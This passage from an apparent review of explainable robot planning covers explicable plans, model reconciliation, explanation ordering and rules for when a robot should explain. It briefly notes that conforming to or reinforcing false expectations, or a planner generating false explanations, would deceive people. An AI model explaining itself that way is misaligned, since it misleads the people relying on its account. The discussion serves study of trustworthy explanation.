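If a robot repeats the same tasks in the same place, its designers can change the place. Sreedharan and colleagues' book suggests redesigning restaurants, warehouses or factories so that the plan people expect is also feasible and efficient for the robot. The designers make the change once, whereas a robot that takes a familiar but inefficient route does extra work every time. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) shows how to find the most explicable plan in a given environment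 with an ordinary planner, by keeping two copies of every fact, one for the robot's state and one for what the person believes about it. The book acknowledges that redesign can be expensive, that it may restrict what the robot can do, and that one layout may not suit every task. Redesign is also of little use in places that can't be prepared in advance, such as a building that has just collapsed.

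The plan a person expects can be dangerous as well as impossible. Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2023), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, describe a robot handing someone a box. The person expects the robot to put it in the nearer of two places, beside a cup. This is harmless if the cup is empty, but if it contains water, the robot might knock it over and cause an electric shock. The person may be unable to see whether the cup contains water. A planner that minimises a weighted sum of plan cost and surprise does not guarantee safety, because it will still choose the nearer place if the weight on surprise is large enough.

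Safe explicable planning replaces the weighted sum with a limit. The robot looks for the policy π that has the highest expected total reward in the human's model, provided that

V(π) ≥ δ × V(π*) in every state

where V is the expected total reward in the robot's own model, π* is the robot's best policy and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With δ at 1, the robot can conform only when doing so costs it nothing. Lower values allow it to give up more.

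Hanni and colleagues demonstrated the method with a robot that brought a napkin to a table. The user would expect the napkin beside the plate, but a vase of water restricted the robot's arm. The robot's best policy was to leave the napkin by the vase, some way from the user. With δ at 0.85, it drove around to the user's side and put the napkin by the plate. With δ at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first.

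The guarantee depends on unsafe behaviour always earning a low average reward. In one simulation, a robot moves along the edge of a cliff to a goal worth 100 points, and a fall loses 100 points. The shortest path earns 94 points and the longest sensible detour earns 90, so Hanni and colleagues suggest setting δ at 90/94, or about 0.96. But if the robot could slip, a policy that otherwise earned 94 points could carry a 2% chance of a fall and still meet that limit.

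Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, address this weakness by setting separate limits on safety and efficiency. They also extend the approach to robots that learn their behaviour, and try to keep risk low during and after learning. They note that people may be unaware of a risk, or so averse to it that a robot following their expectations becomes overcautious.

### Expectations that hide a change

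A safe and feasible plan can still leave the person misinformed. If the robot reaches P17 through P5 and P6, the commander may keep mistaken beliefs about the building and might then send a rescuer through P16, into an obstruction that is on the robot's map. Each time the robot conforms, the person also becomes slightly more confident in a wrong model. Kulkarni and colleagues say that conforming to false expectations or reinforcing them is, in the extreme case, a form of deception.

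One reply is that people learn from watching the robot. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) drops the assumption that the human's model stays fixed while the robot acts, so the planner can account for how each action will change what the person expects next. A robot can then correct some beliefs by its behaviour alone. If the commander saw the robot pass safely from P2 to P3, for example, they would learn that the way was clear. But they would first have to watch it do something alarming, and they would still learn little from its route about the obstruction beyond P16.

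The problem is greater for recommendations, because advice is most useful when it differs from what the person would have done anyway. Bad advice can also be harder to detect when it fits the person's expectations, as may have happened with the dead-end routes in Mason and colleagues' maze study. Someone who favours familiar behaviour could answer that the robot should depart from it whenever the person needs to know about a change, but the robot would then need another way to make its new advice understandable.

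## The view that a robot should explain its model

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati argued that when a robot's plan looks wrong to a person, the robot should keep the plan that is best in its own model and tell the person enough about that model for the plan to look best to them too. This also works when the robot cannot carry out the plan the person expects, as on the rescue map.

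Earlier planning systems could also explain their plans, but most of their explanations showed only that a plan was correct in the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a "soliloquy". Such an explanation may help an engineer who knows the model well, but telling the rescue commander that the route through P2 is optimal would not help, because the commander thinks it leads into a fire.

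One example is Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to tuck in the arm and lower its torso before it moves. Someone directing it may think these steps unnecessary and leave them out, and the robot may then topple over.

### The model reconciliation problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot's model M_R, the human's model of the robot M_H, and a plan π* that is optimal in M_R. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M. Then

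C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R)

but C(π*, M_H) may be greater than C*(M_H). The gap between these last two costs is how much worse the robot's plan looks than the best plan in the person's model.

An explanation is a set of changes to M_H that produces an updated model, M′, in which the gap is smaller:

C(π*, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π*, M_H) − C*(M_H)

The explanation is complete when the left-hand side is zero, which means that no plan beats the robot's in the updated model.

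Every change to the person's model must bring it closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot win acceptance by saying something that contradicts its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this rule could generate false explanations and deceive people.

The method compares models by breaking each one into simple statements, such as "P2 to P3 is clear at the start" or "moving requires a tucked arm". The difference between two models is the set of statements that appear in only one of them. The smallest change to a model adds or removes one statement.

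### Searching for the smallest explanation

The algorithm works outwards from the person's model:

1. It starts with M_H and an empty list of changes.
2. It takes the candidate model with the fewest changes and runs a planner to find the cost of the best plan in it.
3. If the robot's plan costs the same, the search ends, and the changes made so far are the explanation.
4. Otherwise, it creates new candidates, each with one more change towards the robot's model. It skips any model it has already seen and returns to step 2.

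The algorithm tries changes one at a time, then in pairs, then in sets of three, and so on, so the first explanation it finds is as short as possible. Among candidates with the same number of changes, it prioritizes changes that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best, because other changes could not close the gap between the two plans.

The search is slow because each candidate is a new planning problem, and ten differences between the models give 1,024 candidates. In tests on block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten.

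Chakraborti and colleagues also tried an approximate version that replaces the test for optimality with quick checks, such as whether the robot's plan works in the new model. On ten of 12 problems, its explanations were the same length as the full version's. But it saved a lot of time only on the other two, where its explanations were too short to be complete.

### How much to tell

Suppose a Fetch robot has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down. The human does not know that moving requires a tucked arm, that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so they expect the robot to skip the tuck. The robot could explain its plan in four ways.

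| Explanation | What the robot tells the person | Facts in this example | Makes the plan optimal | Later facts can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Every difference between the models | 3 | Yes | No |
| Plan-only | Every difference that concerns an action in the plan | 3 | Not always | Yes |
| Minimally complete | The fewest facts that make the plan optimal | 1 | Yes | Yes |
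| Minimally monotonic | The fewest facts that keep the plan optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model | 2 | Yes | No |

The minimally complete explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, they will expect a separate crouch, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. The minimally monotonic explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. After this explanation, the plan will still look right when the person learns the remaining fact. To find such an explanation, the algorithm starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences between the two models for which the plan stays optimal whichever of them are left unexplained.

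A plan-only explanation is easy to compute, but it can fail when the person is mistaken about an action the robot will not take. The commander's belief about the path from P16 to P17 is such a mistake.

Even a complete explanation does not guarantee that the person will expect the robot's plan. If both actions cost the same, a person given the two-fact explanation might just as well expect the Fetch to crouch without tucking its arm.

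How much an explanation can be shortened depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues removed statements at random from the human's model in three standard sets of planning problems. In block-stacking and rover problems with ten differences between the human's and robot's models, minimally complete explanations needed one to three facts. In delivery problems with five differences, they needed four or five. Minimally monotonic explanations were at most three facts longer, but on the rover problems they took over half an hour to compute, compared with less than two minutes for minimally complete ones.

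The number of facts in an explanation is also only a rough guide to its quality. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a problem can have several minimal explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

### What the commander needs to hear

In an example from Sreedharan and colleagues' book, the commander is wrong about two paths and the door at P8. The robot corrects only the beliefs about the paths, explaining that the path from P16 to P17 is blocked and the path from P2 to P3 is clear.

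If the robot mentions only that P2 to P3 is clear, the commander will no longer think its route leads into a fire. But the way through P16 will still look open and, assuming it is the better of the two, the robot will seem to be taking a detour. If the robot mentions only that P16 to P17 is blocked, the commander will rule out the expected route but still think there is a fire between P2 and P3. The best plan in the commander's model is then to clear the rubble between P5 and P6.

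With both facts, the robot's plan is optimal in the commander's model. The two models then differ only about the door, and correcting that would make them identical, so no later fact from the robot's model can overturn this explanation. The commander is still wrong about the door, which could matter if a later task leads through it. Minimal explanations thus share a weakness with explicable plans, though in a milder form, since they leave mistakes in place that do not affect the current plan.

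### The 2019 study

Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Grover and Kambhampati tested these ideas on people in a 2019 paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. It reports two experiments with a mock search-and-rescue task, in which debris had made a teammate's map out of date.

In the first, 22 students played the robot. They saw the true map, the teammate's faulty map and a plan, and marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. Each explained 12 plans. Twelve students could give as much information as they liked, while the other ten were told to give as little as necessary.

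Participants in the unrestricted group mostly marked every difference, perhaps because there were few differences and no time limit. The researchers had predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without prompting. Participants in the restricted group mostly gave minimally complete explanations. Plan-only explanations were rare in both groups.

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues take these results as a sign that people often come up with such explanations naturally. However, the researchers had told participants to explain by annotating the map, so the experiment cannot show that people would choose this method themselves. Participants were also more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with that of a specific alternative.

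In the second experiment, 27 participants played the commander. On each of 12 maps, they saw a plan and decided whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They could also pass without penalty, or give up 5 points for an explanation. When the robot proposed its own optimal plan, those who requested an explanation received a minimally complete, plan-only or full-disclosure one at random.

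The great majority of participants who asked for an explanation reached the right conclusion. They usually did so even with plan-only explanations, some of which could show that a plan would work but not that it was optimal. This suggests that people can use a short list of corrections to judge a plan. But participants chose when to ask, so the results do not show how much the explanations improved their judgment.

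Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that they trusted the robot more. But all the plans were workable, so the experiment could not show whether people would have trusted a bad plan too.

### Putting the facts in order

An explanation with the right facts can still be hard to follow if the facts come in the wrong order. In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) give the example of Amy, who wants to go to an outlet mall with her friend Monica. Monica replies that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that they should go to the park instead because it is a holiday and the shops are closed. Her first two remarks make Amy's plan look better, but the third rules it out.

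A progressive explanation orders the facts to keep such changes small. After each fact, the algorithm computes the best plan in the person's updated model and measures its distance from the previous best plan. It then picks the order with the smallest total distance. The simplest measure of distance is the change in the plan's cost. In the example, the mall trip costs 5, or 1 with the car and good weather. The park trip costs 10, or 9 with both. In Monica's order, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9, a total change of 12. If Monica mentions the holiday first, the cost rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 9, a total change of 6.

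Zhang and Zakershahrak tested this ordering in simulations, scoring each explanation by its total squared change in cost, which penalises large jumps more heavily. On one rover problem, progressive explanations averaged 83, compared with 97 for the shortest explanations, but took nearly five times as long to compute. On a second problem, the totals were almost equal.

Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) later tested, in *Order Matters*, whether the order in which changes are explained matters to people. They asked online participants to guide someone out of an office building after an earthquake by explaining one change at a time, such as a fire or a power cut. An algorithm learned which orders people preferred from 66 responses, then matched 23 of 27 human explanations in new scenarios.

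The researchers next trained the algorithm on explanations from an escape task, and gave 87 new participants a list of danger zones in one of three orders. Of those who received the order the algorithm had learned, 26 of 27 found the correct route, compared with 41 of 48 with a random order and 8 of 12 with an order based on distance from the start. Participants given the learned order also reported the lowest workload. The difference in accuracy between the learned and random orders could easily be due to chance. The researchers excluded almost half of the people they had recruited, either for failing a check question or for taking more than four minutes. If one order made more people run out of time, these exclusions would distort the comparison.

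### Explaining during the task

The robot can also spread the facts over the course of the task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, divide an explanation into parts and deliver each just before the action that would otherwise look wrong. They propose three versions:

- The first makes the whole plan up to that point match what the person would expect, and avoids later facts that would make earlier actions look wrong.
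- The second explains only the next action, on the assumption that a busy person does not look back.
- The third allows for several equally good plans in the person's model, and explains only when none of them begins as the robot's does.

The researchers recruited 150 people online to supervise a simulated Mars rover while solving puzzles. They did not tell participants that the rover had limited storage or had to calibrate its camera, so some of its actions would look odd. Participants marked each of 30 actions, including two deliberate errors, as questionable or not.

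With online explanations, participants questioned about five actions on average and judged 85% to 87% of actions correctly. Those who received a minimally complete explanation at the start questioned 7.3 actions and judged 80% correctly. A group that received the same facts at arbitrary moments did worst, questioning 8.8 actions and judging 75% correctly. Breaking up an explanation therefore seems to help only if each part comes when the person needs it.

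Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the smaller number of questioned actions as greater trust, but it could equally reflect better understanding. They excluded 56 participants, more than a third of those recruited, for missing at least one of the two errors. These exclusions were spread almost evenly across the groups, so there is no sign that online explanations made people less alert.

These methods would be hard to apply directly to the drone in the mine search, because the drone cannot predict which changes of path it will have to explain. The methods assume that the robot has already chosen a plan and can list the differences that need explaining. The practical form of the first version also has to prepare all its parts before the task begins.

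### Why this path and not that one

People who ask why a robot chose a plan often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why this and not that?" A minimally complete explanation does so for every possible alternative at once, which can be more than the person wants. If the person names a set of alternatives, Sreedharan and colleagues require only that

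C(π*, M′) ≤ C(π′, M′) for every plan π′ in that set.

Suppose the commander asks why the robot does not clear the rubble between P5 and P6. The robot only needs to say that P2 to P3 is clear, which is enough to show that its own route costs less than clearing the rubble. It does not have to mention P16. But if the commander then asks about P16, the two answers together are as long as the original explanation.

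Another approach lets the person test the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats a contrastive question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If the commander asks why the robot does not take the path from P16 to P17, the planner searches for a plan that does. It will find none, so the commander learns that the expected route is impossible. The robot can show this without knowing what the commander believed, but the commander still won't know why the route is impossible.

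Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025) extends both approaches to systems that combine separate actions with continuous change, such as a robot that chooses where to go while its battery drains. People can ask, for example, what would happen if an action came before a certain time or did not occur. The program builds a modified model in which every valid plan meets that condition, then compares a plan from this model with the original.

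A failed search is harder to interpret in these systems, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists. Sarwar therefore uses a separate analysis to prove, within set limits, that no plan exists. When a person wrongly believes that a task is possible, the program searches for a small group of constraints that conflict, but would not if any one were removed. For example, a robot with a top speed of one metre per second cannot travel 100 metres in 90 seconds. Changing the speed, the distance or the deadline could resolve the conflict, so an explanation has to mention all three. Sarwar tested this method on models of warehouse automation and water-level monitoring.

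A robot may have several workable plans, for example when someone asks it to "bring me a drink" without naming one. In *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025) have the robot compare two such plans by cost, expected duration and number of tasks, and describe how they differ. In tests on several planning problems, their algorithm produced shorter accounts than an earlier one because it left out repeated information. They did not test whether people understood these accounts better. One advantage of describing the differences is that a person who prefers the plan the robot ranked lower can say so.

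### Objections to model reconciliation

The most basic objection is that the robot may be wrong. Since every change moves the person's model towards the robot's, a robot that had failed to detect a fire between P2 and P3 would try to talk the commander out of a true belief. Zhang and Zakershahrak reply that a robot with evidence of an error should already have updated its model, and that explaining may reveal other errors. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise say that the person may try to correct the robot in response. But this works only if the person has better information and speaks up, and the search algorithm never changes the robot's model. Methods that let either side correct the other require a different kind of exchange.

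The method also requires a model of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn this model, but for simplicity they assume that the robot already has it, in the same format as its own. The assumption is most reasonable in tasks like search and rescue, where everyone starts with the same map. Elsewhere the robot has to estimate the person's model, and minimal explanations are particularly vulnerable to a wrong estimate because they contain no extra facts. If the robot wrongly assumes that the commander knows the fire is out, it will leave out that fact, which is one of the two the commander needs.

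Finally, a complete explanation makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's updated model, but the person still has to work out that it is optimal. The 2017 paper assumes that people can plan as well as the robot's planner. For those who cannot, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest simplifying the problem or showing one example of a worse alternative. They concede that researchers are far from able to predict how much mental effort an explanation will take.

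In the second experiment of the 2019 study, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was optimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the difficulty of checking a plan. When the plan was not optimal on their map, and the theory implied that they needed an explanation, participants did not ask for one about 40% of the time. Some may not have noticed the problem, and others may have judged the plan to be suboptimal without suspecting that their map was wrong.

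## The view that a robot should explain only when expectations break

People do not always ask for an explanation when they need one, so a robot cannot simply wait for questions. But if it explains everything unasked, people spend time on useless explanations. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) propose that a robot should explain a recommendation only when it differs from what the person expects. They call such an explanation a justification because its purpose is to persuade the person that the surprising advice is sound.

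### The cost of silence

Luebbers and colleagues accept that a robot can skip explanations when little depends on its advice, or when people already follow that advice without question. Neither condition is likely to hold in a search for mines.

A robot's silence seems to damage trust most when the robot does something unwelcome. In the study by Kox and colleagues, trust fell when a robot left the agreed route without giving a reason. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that trust also fell after a robot declined to help a teammate during a mission, but it recovered faster and more fully among participants who heard why the robot could not help straight away.

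People also say that they want explanations mainly when something unusual happens. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 participants watched 16 videos of robots that worked smoothly with people, made mistakes or could not do what someone wanted. They rated possible responses, such as apologising, asking for help or explaining why. Explaining why was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

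### Whether people tire of explanations

An explanation takes time to read, and people may not bother if it supports what they already think. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. They spent only a little over half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of their first choices, so they had little reason to read closely.

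Luebbers and colleagues go further, claiming that frequent explanations lead to habituation, in which people respond less to something as it is repeated. The research they cite comes from outside robotics and includes a 1966 article on habituation in the nervous system, an experiment on video games and a 2016 study of computer security messages. The security study is more about interruption than repetition. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, an account from the researchers' business school, nearly nine in ten participants disregarded messages that appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid more attention to messages at quieter moments, such as while a page was loading. These findings are a good reason to time explanations carefully, but they do not show that people tire of them.

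Medicine offers better evidence, because clinical software has been interrupting doctors and nurses for years. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than a million reminders that 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York received between 2010 and 2013. They wanted to find out whether clinicians ignore reminders because there are too many to sort through, or because any reminder loses its effect as it becomes familiar.

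The results favoured the first explanation. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for each five-percentage-point increase in the share that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline steadily over time. The data are observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. If the pattern carries over to robots, giving many explanations at once or repeating old ones is a greater risk than continuing to explain things month after month.

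Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. According to the review, the study relied partly on nurses' own reports and could not establish cause.

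Habituation can also be useful. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) splits the effect of an algorithm's advice on experienced users into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The habituation effect may be an improvement if, for example, people learn to follow the tool more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Someone who skips a drone's explanations may be bored, or may have learned when the drone is reliable. An experiment could measure habituation to a robot's explanations by comparing, at the same point in the task, people who have received them from the start with people who are receiving their first one.

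Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) came closer to this question in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* by varying a robot's explanations over four rounds. Fifty-five people helped the robot put objects on a shelf. When the robot failed, it explained the problem and asked for help. Some participants heard explanations of the same length every time, whether short, medium or full. For others, the robot began with full explanations, then shortened them, either at once or step by step until it only shook its head and gestured.

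The length of the explanation mattered most when the robot could not reach the right place on the shelf. In the short version, the robot said only that it could not place the object and asked the person to do it, and people tended to put the object on the wrong level. In each of the last two rounds, eight of the 11 people who always heard the full version solved this problem, compared with two of the 11 who always heard the short one. Participants whose explanations became shorter did about as well as those who always heard the full version while the robot still spoke, but did worse when it only gestured. With 11 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, but it suggests that a robot can save people's time by shortening its explanation of a familiar problem rather than dropping it.

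Some evidence goes against selective explanation. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of an AI's recommendations on very small screens. Explanations slowed people's choices, but participants were less satisfied with adaptive explanations, which appeared with only some recommendations, than with one of the two kinds that always appeared. The adaptive explanations were also more structured than that kind, so their timing may not have been the reason. Still, people may like having an explanation available even when they don't need it.

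### A rule for when to speak

Luebbers and colleagues base their rule on value of information, a theory from the 1960s about how much it is worth to learn something before making a decision. Robots usually use it to decide whether to ask a person a question, but here the robot uses it to decide whether to tell the person something. It weighs the value of an explanation against the effort of reading it and the interruption to the person's work.

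The rule starts from two ways in which advice can be surprising. The robot and the person may disagree about how much there is to gain:

D = |reward the robot expects from its recommended path − reward the person expects from their own path|

The robot and the person may also agree on the likely reward but have different routes in mind. A second quantity, T, measures the distance between the recommended path and the one the person expects. The robot uses its last recommendation as an estimate of the expected path.

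The value of a justification is the largest of three weighted terms:

V = max(αD, βT, λD + κT)

The robot explains if V is greater than the cost, C. Designers set the four weights and the cost for each task. (The paper writes γ where λ appears here, although it also uses γ for the discount in the formula for T.)

The first two terms detect a large difference in reward or in path, while the third detects moderate differences in both. Suppose α and β are 1, λ and κ are 0.7, and the cost is 2. If D and T are both 1.6, neither is enough alone, but the combined term is 2.24, so the robot explains. For this to work as intended, λ and κ have to be smaller than α and β. If λ were at least α and κ at least β, the combined term would never be smaller than either of the other two terms, so the designers could drop those two.

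In the treasure hunt that Luebbers and colleagues used to test the rule, T compares the cells of a grid that each path passes through:

T = Σγ^d

The sum covers every cell that is on only one of the two paths. For each cell, d is the straight-line distance from the person, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Because γ^d shrinks as d grows, a difference near the person counts for more than one far away. This weighting reflects earlier findings that people care more about the actions closest to them.

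Suppose an arrow has been leading someone three cells east. New readings reveal an equally promising cell to the west, and the arrow now leads three cells west. The expected rewards are the same, so D is 0. The two paths differ in two cells at each of distances 1, 2 and 3. Let the path weight β be 1, the discount 0.8 and the cost 2, with κ smaller than β. The value of an explanation is then T. The table also shows what happens when the same difference lies further ahead.

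| Distances of the cells that differ (two at each) | T | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512) = 3.90 | Explains |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 2 × (0.512 + 0.410 + 0.328) = 2.50 | Explains |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 2 × (0.262 + 0.210 + 0.168) = 1.28 | Stays silent |

A robot that stays silent about a distant change can still explain it in time. As the person walks towards the point where the paths diverge, T rises. If the person still expects the old path, T exceeds the cost while that point is still a few cells away.

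The rule handles switchbacks well because a reversal beside the person produces a large T even when there is nothing to gain or lose. Oddly, though, D can also be large enough to trigger a justification when the arrow has not moved, if the drone becomes much more confident about the treasure the person is already walking towards.

The formula for T also does not account for the order in which a path visits its cells. Suppose a plan covers two targets, and the robot changes its advice from "east, then west" to "west, then east". The person has to turn around, but both paths cover the same cells, so T is 0. In the treasure hunt, the displayed path ended at the next place to dig, which avoids the problem if the robot compares only the path up to that point.

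More importantly, the cost does not depend on how recently the robot last explained something. If a noisy sensor made the arrow swing back and forth, the rule would require a justification for each swing. Ancker and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of repetition does the most harm. Designers could raise the cost after each explanation and let it fall again over the next few turns.

### The timing study

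To test the rule, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction videos of the treasure hunt. The game is much like the mine search, with several drones guiding a player through a maze. The students watched three games of 21 turns each, in random order. The video paused whenever the robot could offer a justification, and the students rated how useful one would be at that moment, from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful).

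| When the video paused | Number of pauses | Mean usefulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 | 1.47 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 | 1.31 |
| When the rule called for a justification | 5 | 4.16 | 0.74 |

The comparison with the fixed interval is more informative because both games had five pauses, so the higher rating for the rule reflects when the pauses came. The low average for explaining at every turn is close to what one would expect if only a few moments in a game call for an explanation. If five of the 21 pauses had been rated 4.16, the other 16 would have needed to average only about 1.8 to produce the overall figure. The low average therefore does not mean that the explanations were tiring, or that the useful ones lost their value among the rest.

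The study measured ratings rather than behaviour. The students did not play the game, so they had no route of their own to give up and no work that an explanation could interrupt. They were also experts, who may notice a change of plan sooner than most people. The same paper reports a larger online experiment in which people played the game, but it compared four kinds of justification and used the timing rule in every group that received them, so it did not test different ways of timing them.

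### Learning what people find surprising

Later researchers have proposed other triggers for explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) bases its trigger on how surprising an action is. A belief-desire-intention robot's program represents its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has adopted to reach them. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks the robot to load used cups into the dishwasher. The person expects it to go to the table first, but it goes to the dishwasher because it cannot open the door while holding the cups.

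In a survey, 33 people each read at least three of six such scenarios. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3, which would raise an even chance to about 77%. Participants preferred explanations that gave the key circumstances behind the action, such as the closed door. These scored 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.53 for explanations that only named the action.

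For every action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that people expect to follow it. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains each pair of actions only the first time it occurs. Designers can fill in obvious pairs beforehand, such as opening a door and going through it, and can keep separate lists for different users.

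Unlike the rule of Luebbers and colleagues, this method limits repetition. But it assumes that explaining an action once makes people expect it from then on. Once the robot had explained why it goes to the dishwasher first, it would not explain doing so again, even on a day when the door was already open. The method would suit a search drone even less, because the drone would explain its first switchback but not later ones, although each comes from a different sensor reading. Wang and colleagues built a working software prototype but have not tested it with users.

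### Choosing what to say first

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* deals with a robot that someone has already asked about its plan. The robot calculates the information gain of each possible statement, which is how much the statement would reduce the gap between the robot's own model and its estimate of the person's model of the robot. If the person thinks four goals are equally likely, a statement that rules out all but the right one yields two bits of information about the goal, while one that fits all four equally well yields none.

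In a test with ten people, a robot in a simulated warehouse had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants read its plan one action at a time and tried to pick its goal from three options. When the most informative actions came first, they were right 85% of the time after reading about a fifth of the plan. They needed half of the plan to do as well when the actions came in reverse order, and almost all of it when the actions came in the order the robot would perform them. The goals consisted of the objects and the exit, and the informative order tended to begin with those, so the first few statements nearly revealed the goal.

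Information gain could also serve as a trigger. The robot would speak when its best statement would provide more than a set amount of information, and stop when the remaining gap was small. Unlike with a rule based on paths, the robot might then explain itself even when the person has no particular expectation to break. For example, an operator who comes across an unfamiliar robot in a corridor may have no idea what it is doing.

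### Waiting until a false belief gets in the way

A robot can also detect that someone is mistaken and decide there is no need to say so. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a household robot can stay silent about a person's false belief until that belief blocks what the person is trying to do. In one simulated scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until he looks for the apple and cannot find it, then fetches it from the refrigerator.

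By this standard, the rescue robot was right not to mention the door at P8. But waiting until a belief gets in the way is reasonable only when the delay does little harm. David loses a few moments looking for an apple, whereas a rescuer sent towards P16 could walk into an obstruction. In a rescue, the robot would have to explain when it could foresee that the belief would cause trouble.

The researchers also built MindClaw, a system for the task. It keeps separate records of where things are and where each person thinks they are, and checks whether any difference is holding someone up. In simulated homes, it stepped in at the right time in just over a third of the cases that called for help, and almost never stepped in when no help was needed. None of the general-purpose AI models they tested, which included GPT-5.4 but not the stronger models released since, stepped in on time in more than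 about 12% of cases.

The results also show that rewarding a robot for staying quiet can be misleading. One model never intervened, so it had a perfect record when silence was correct and scored 50 out of 100 on a measure that averaged timely help with correct silence. GPT-5.4 scored only 55 on that measure, and MindClaw scored 68. A test of any rule for selective explanation has to count the explanations that people needed but did not get, as well as the unnecessary ones they did get.

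### Mistakes the robot does not know about

All these triggers depend on the robot's own estimate of whether something is wrong. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied what happens when the robot misunderstands a person without realising it. In their example, someone says, "It's dark in here." In the evening, the speaker probably wants the robot to turn on a lamp, but in the morning, to open the curtains.

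Thirty-two people gave instructions to robots in two physical tasks, one where errors had minor consequences and one where they had serious ones. The robots interpreted the instructions either correctly or incorrectly, and either said what they had understood or acted silently. Participants found it took the least effort when a robot understood them correctly and acted silently. When a robot silently acted on a wrong interpretation, participants had to notice and correct the mistake themselves.

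In the task with serious consequences, participants valued spoken confirmation even though it took more effort. A timing rule could account for this by penalizing explanations less when more is at stake. But if the robot has misunderstood an instruction and its estimate of the person's expectations rests on the same misunderstanding, it may find no mismatch to explain. Confirming the instruction aloud gives the person a chance to catch the error before the robot acts on it.

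## The view that either side may need correcting

A robot that confirms an instruction aloud lets a person catch its mistake. This helps only if the person can then change what the robot believes, which one-way model reconciliation does not allow. Moorman and colleagues point out that robots that learn from demonstrations have the opposite limitation, since they treat the person as the expert. They argue that in real settings neither side is likely to start with a complete model, so each should be able to correct the other.

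The drone in the mine search had this problem. Luebbers notes that MARS gives people no way to influence where the robot searches, even though a trained rescuer may know that part of an area is not worth exploring. The thesis proposes letting experts sketch on the shared probability map to raise or lower the estimated chance of finding a target in a region.

Robots can be wrong about goals as well as facts. Evidence can settle whether a door is locked, but no sensor reading can show that a person is wrong to prefer staying hidden to arriving quickly. The person therefore needs to be able to refuse a change of plan, even when the robot has its facts right.

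### Letting the person refuse a new route

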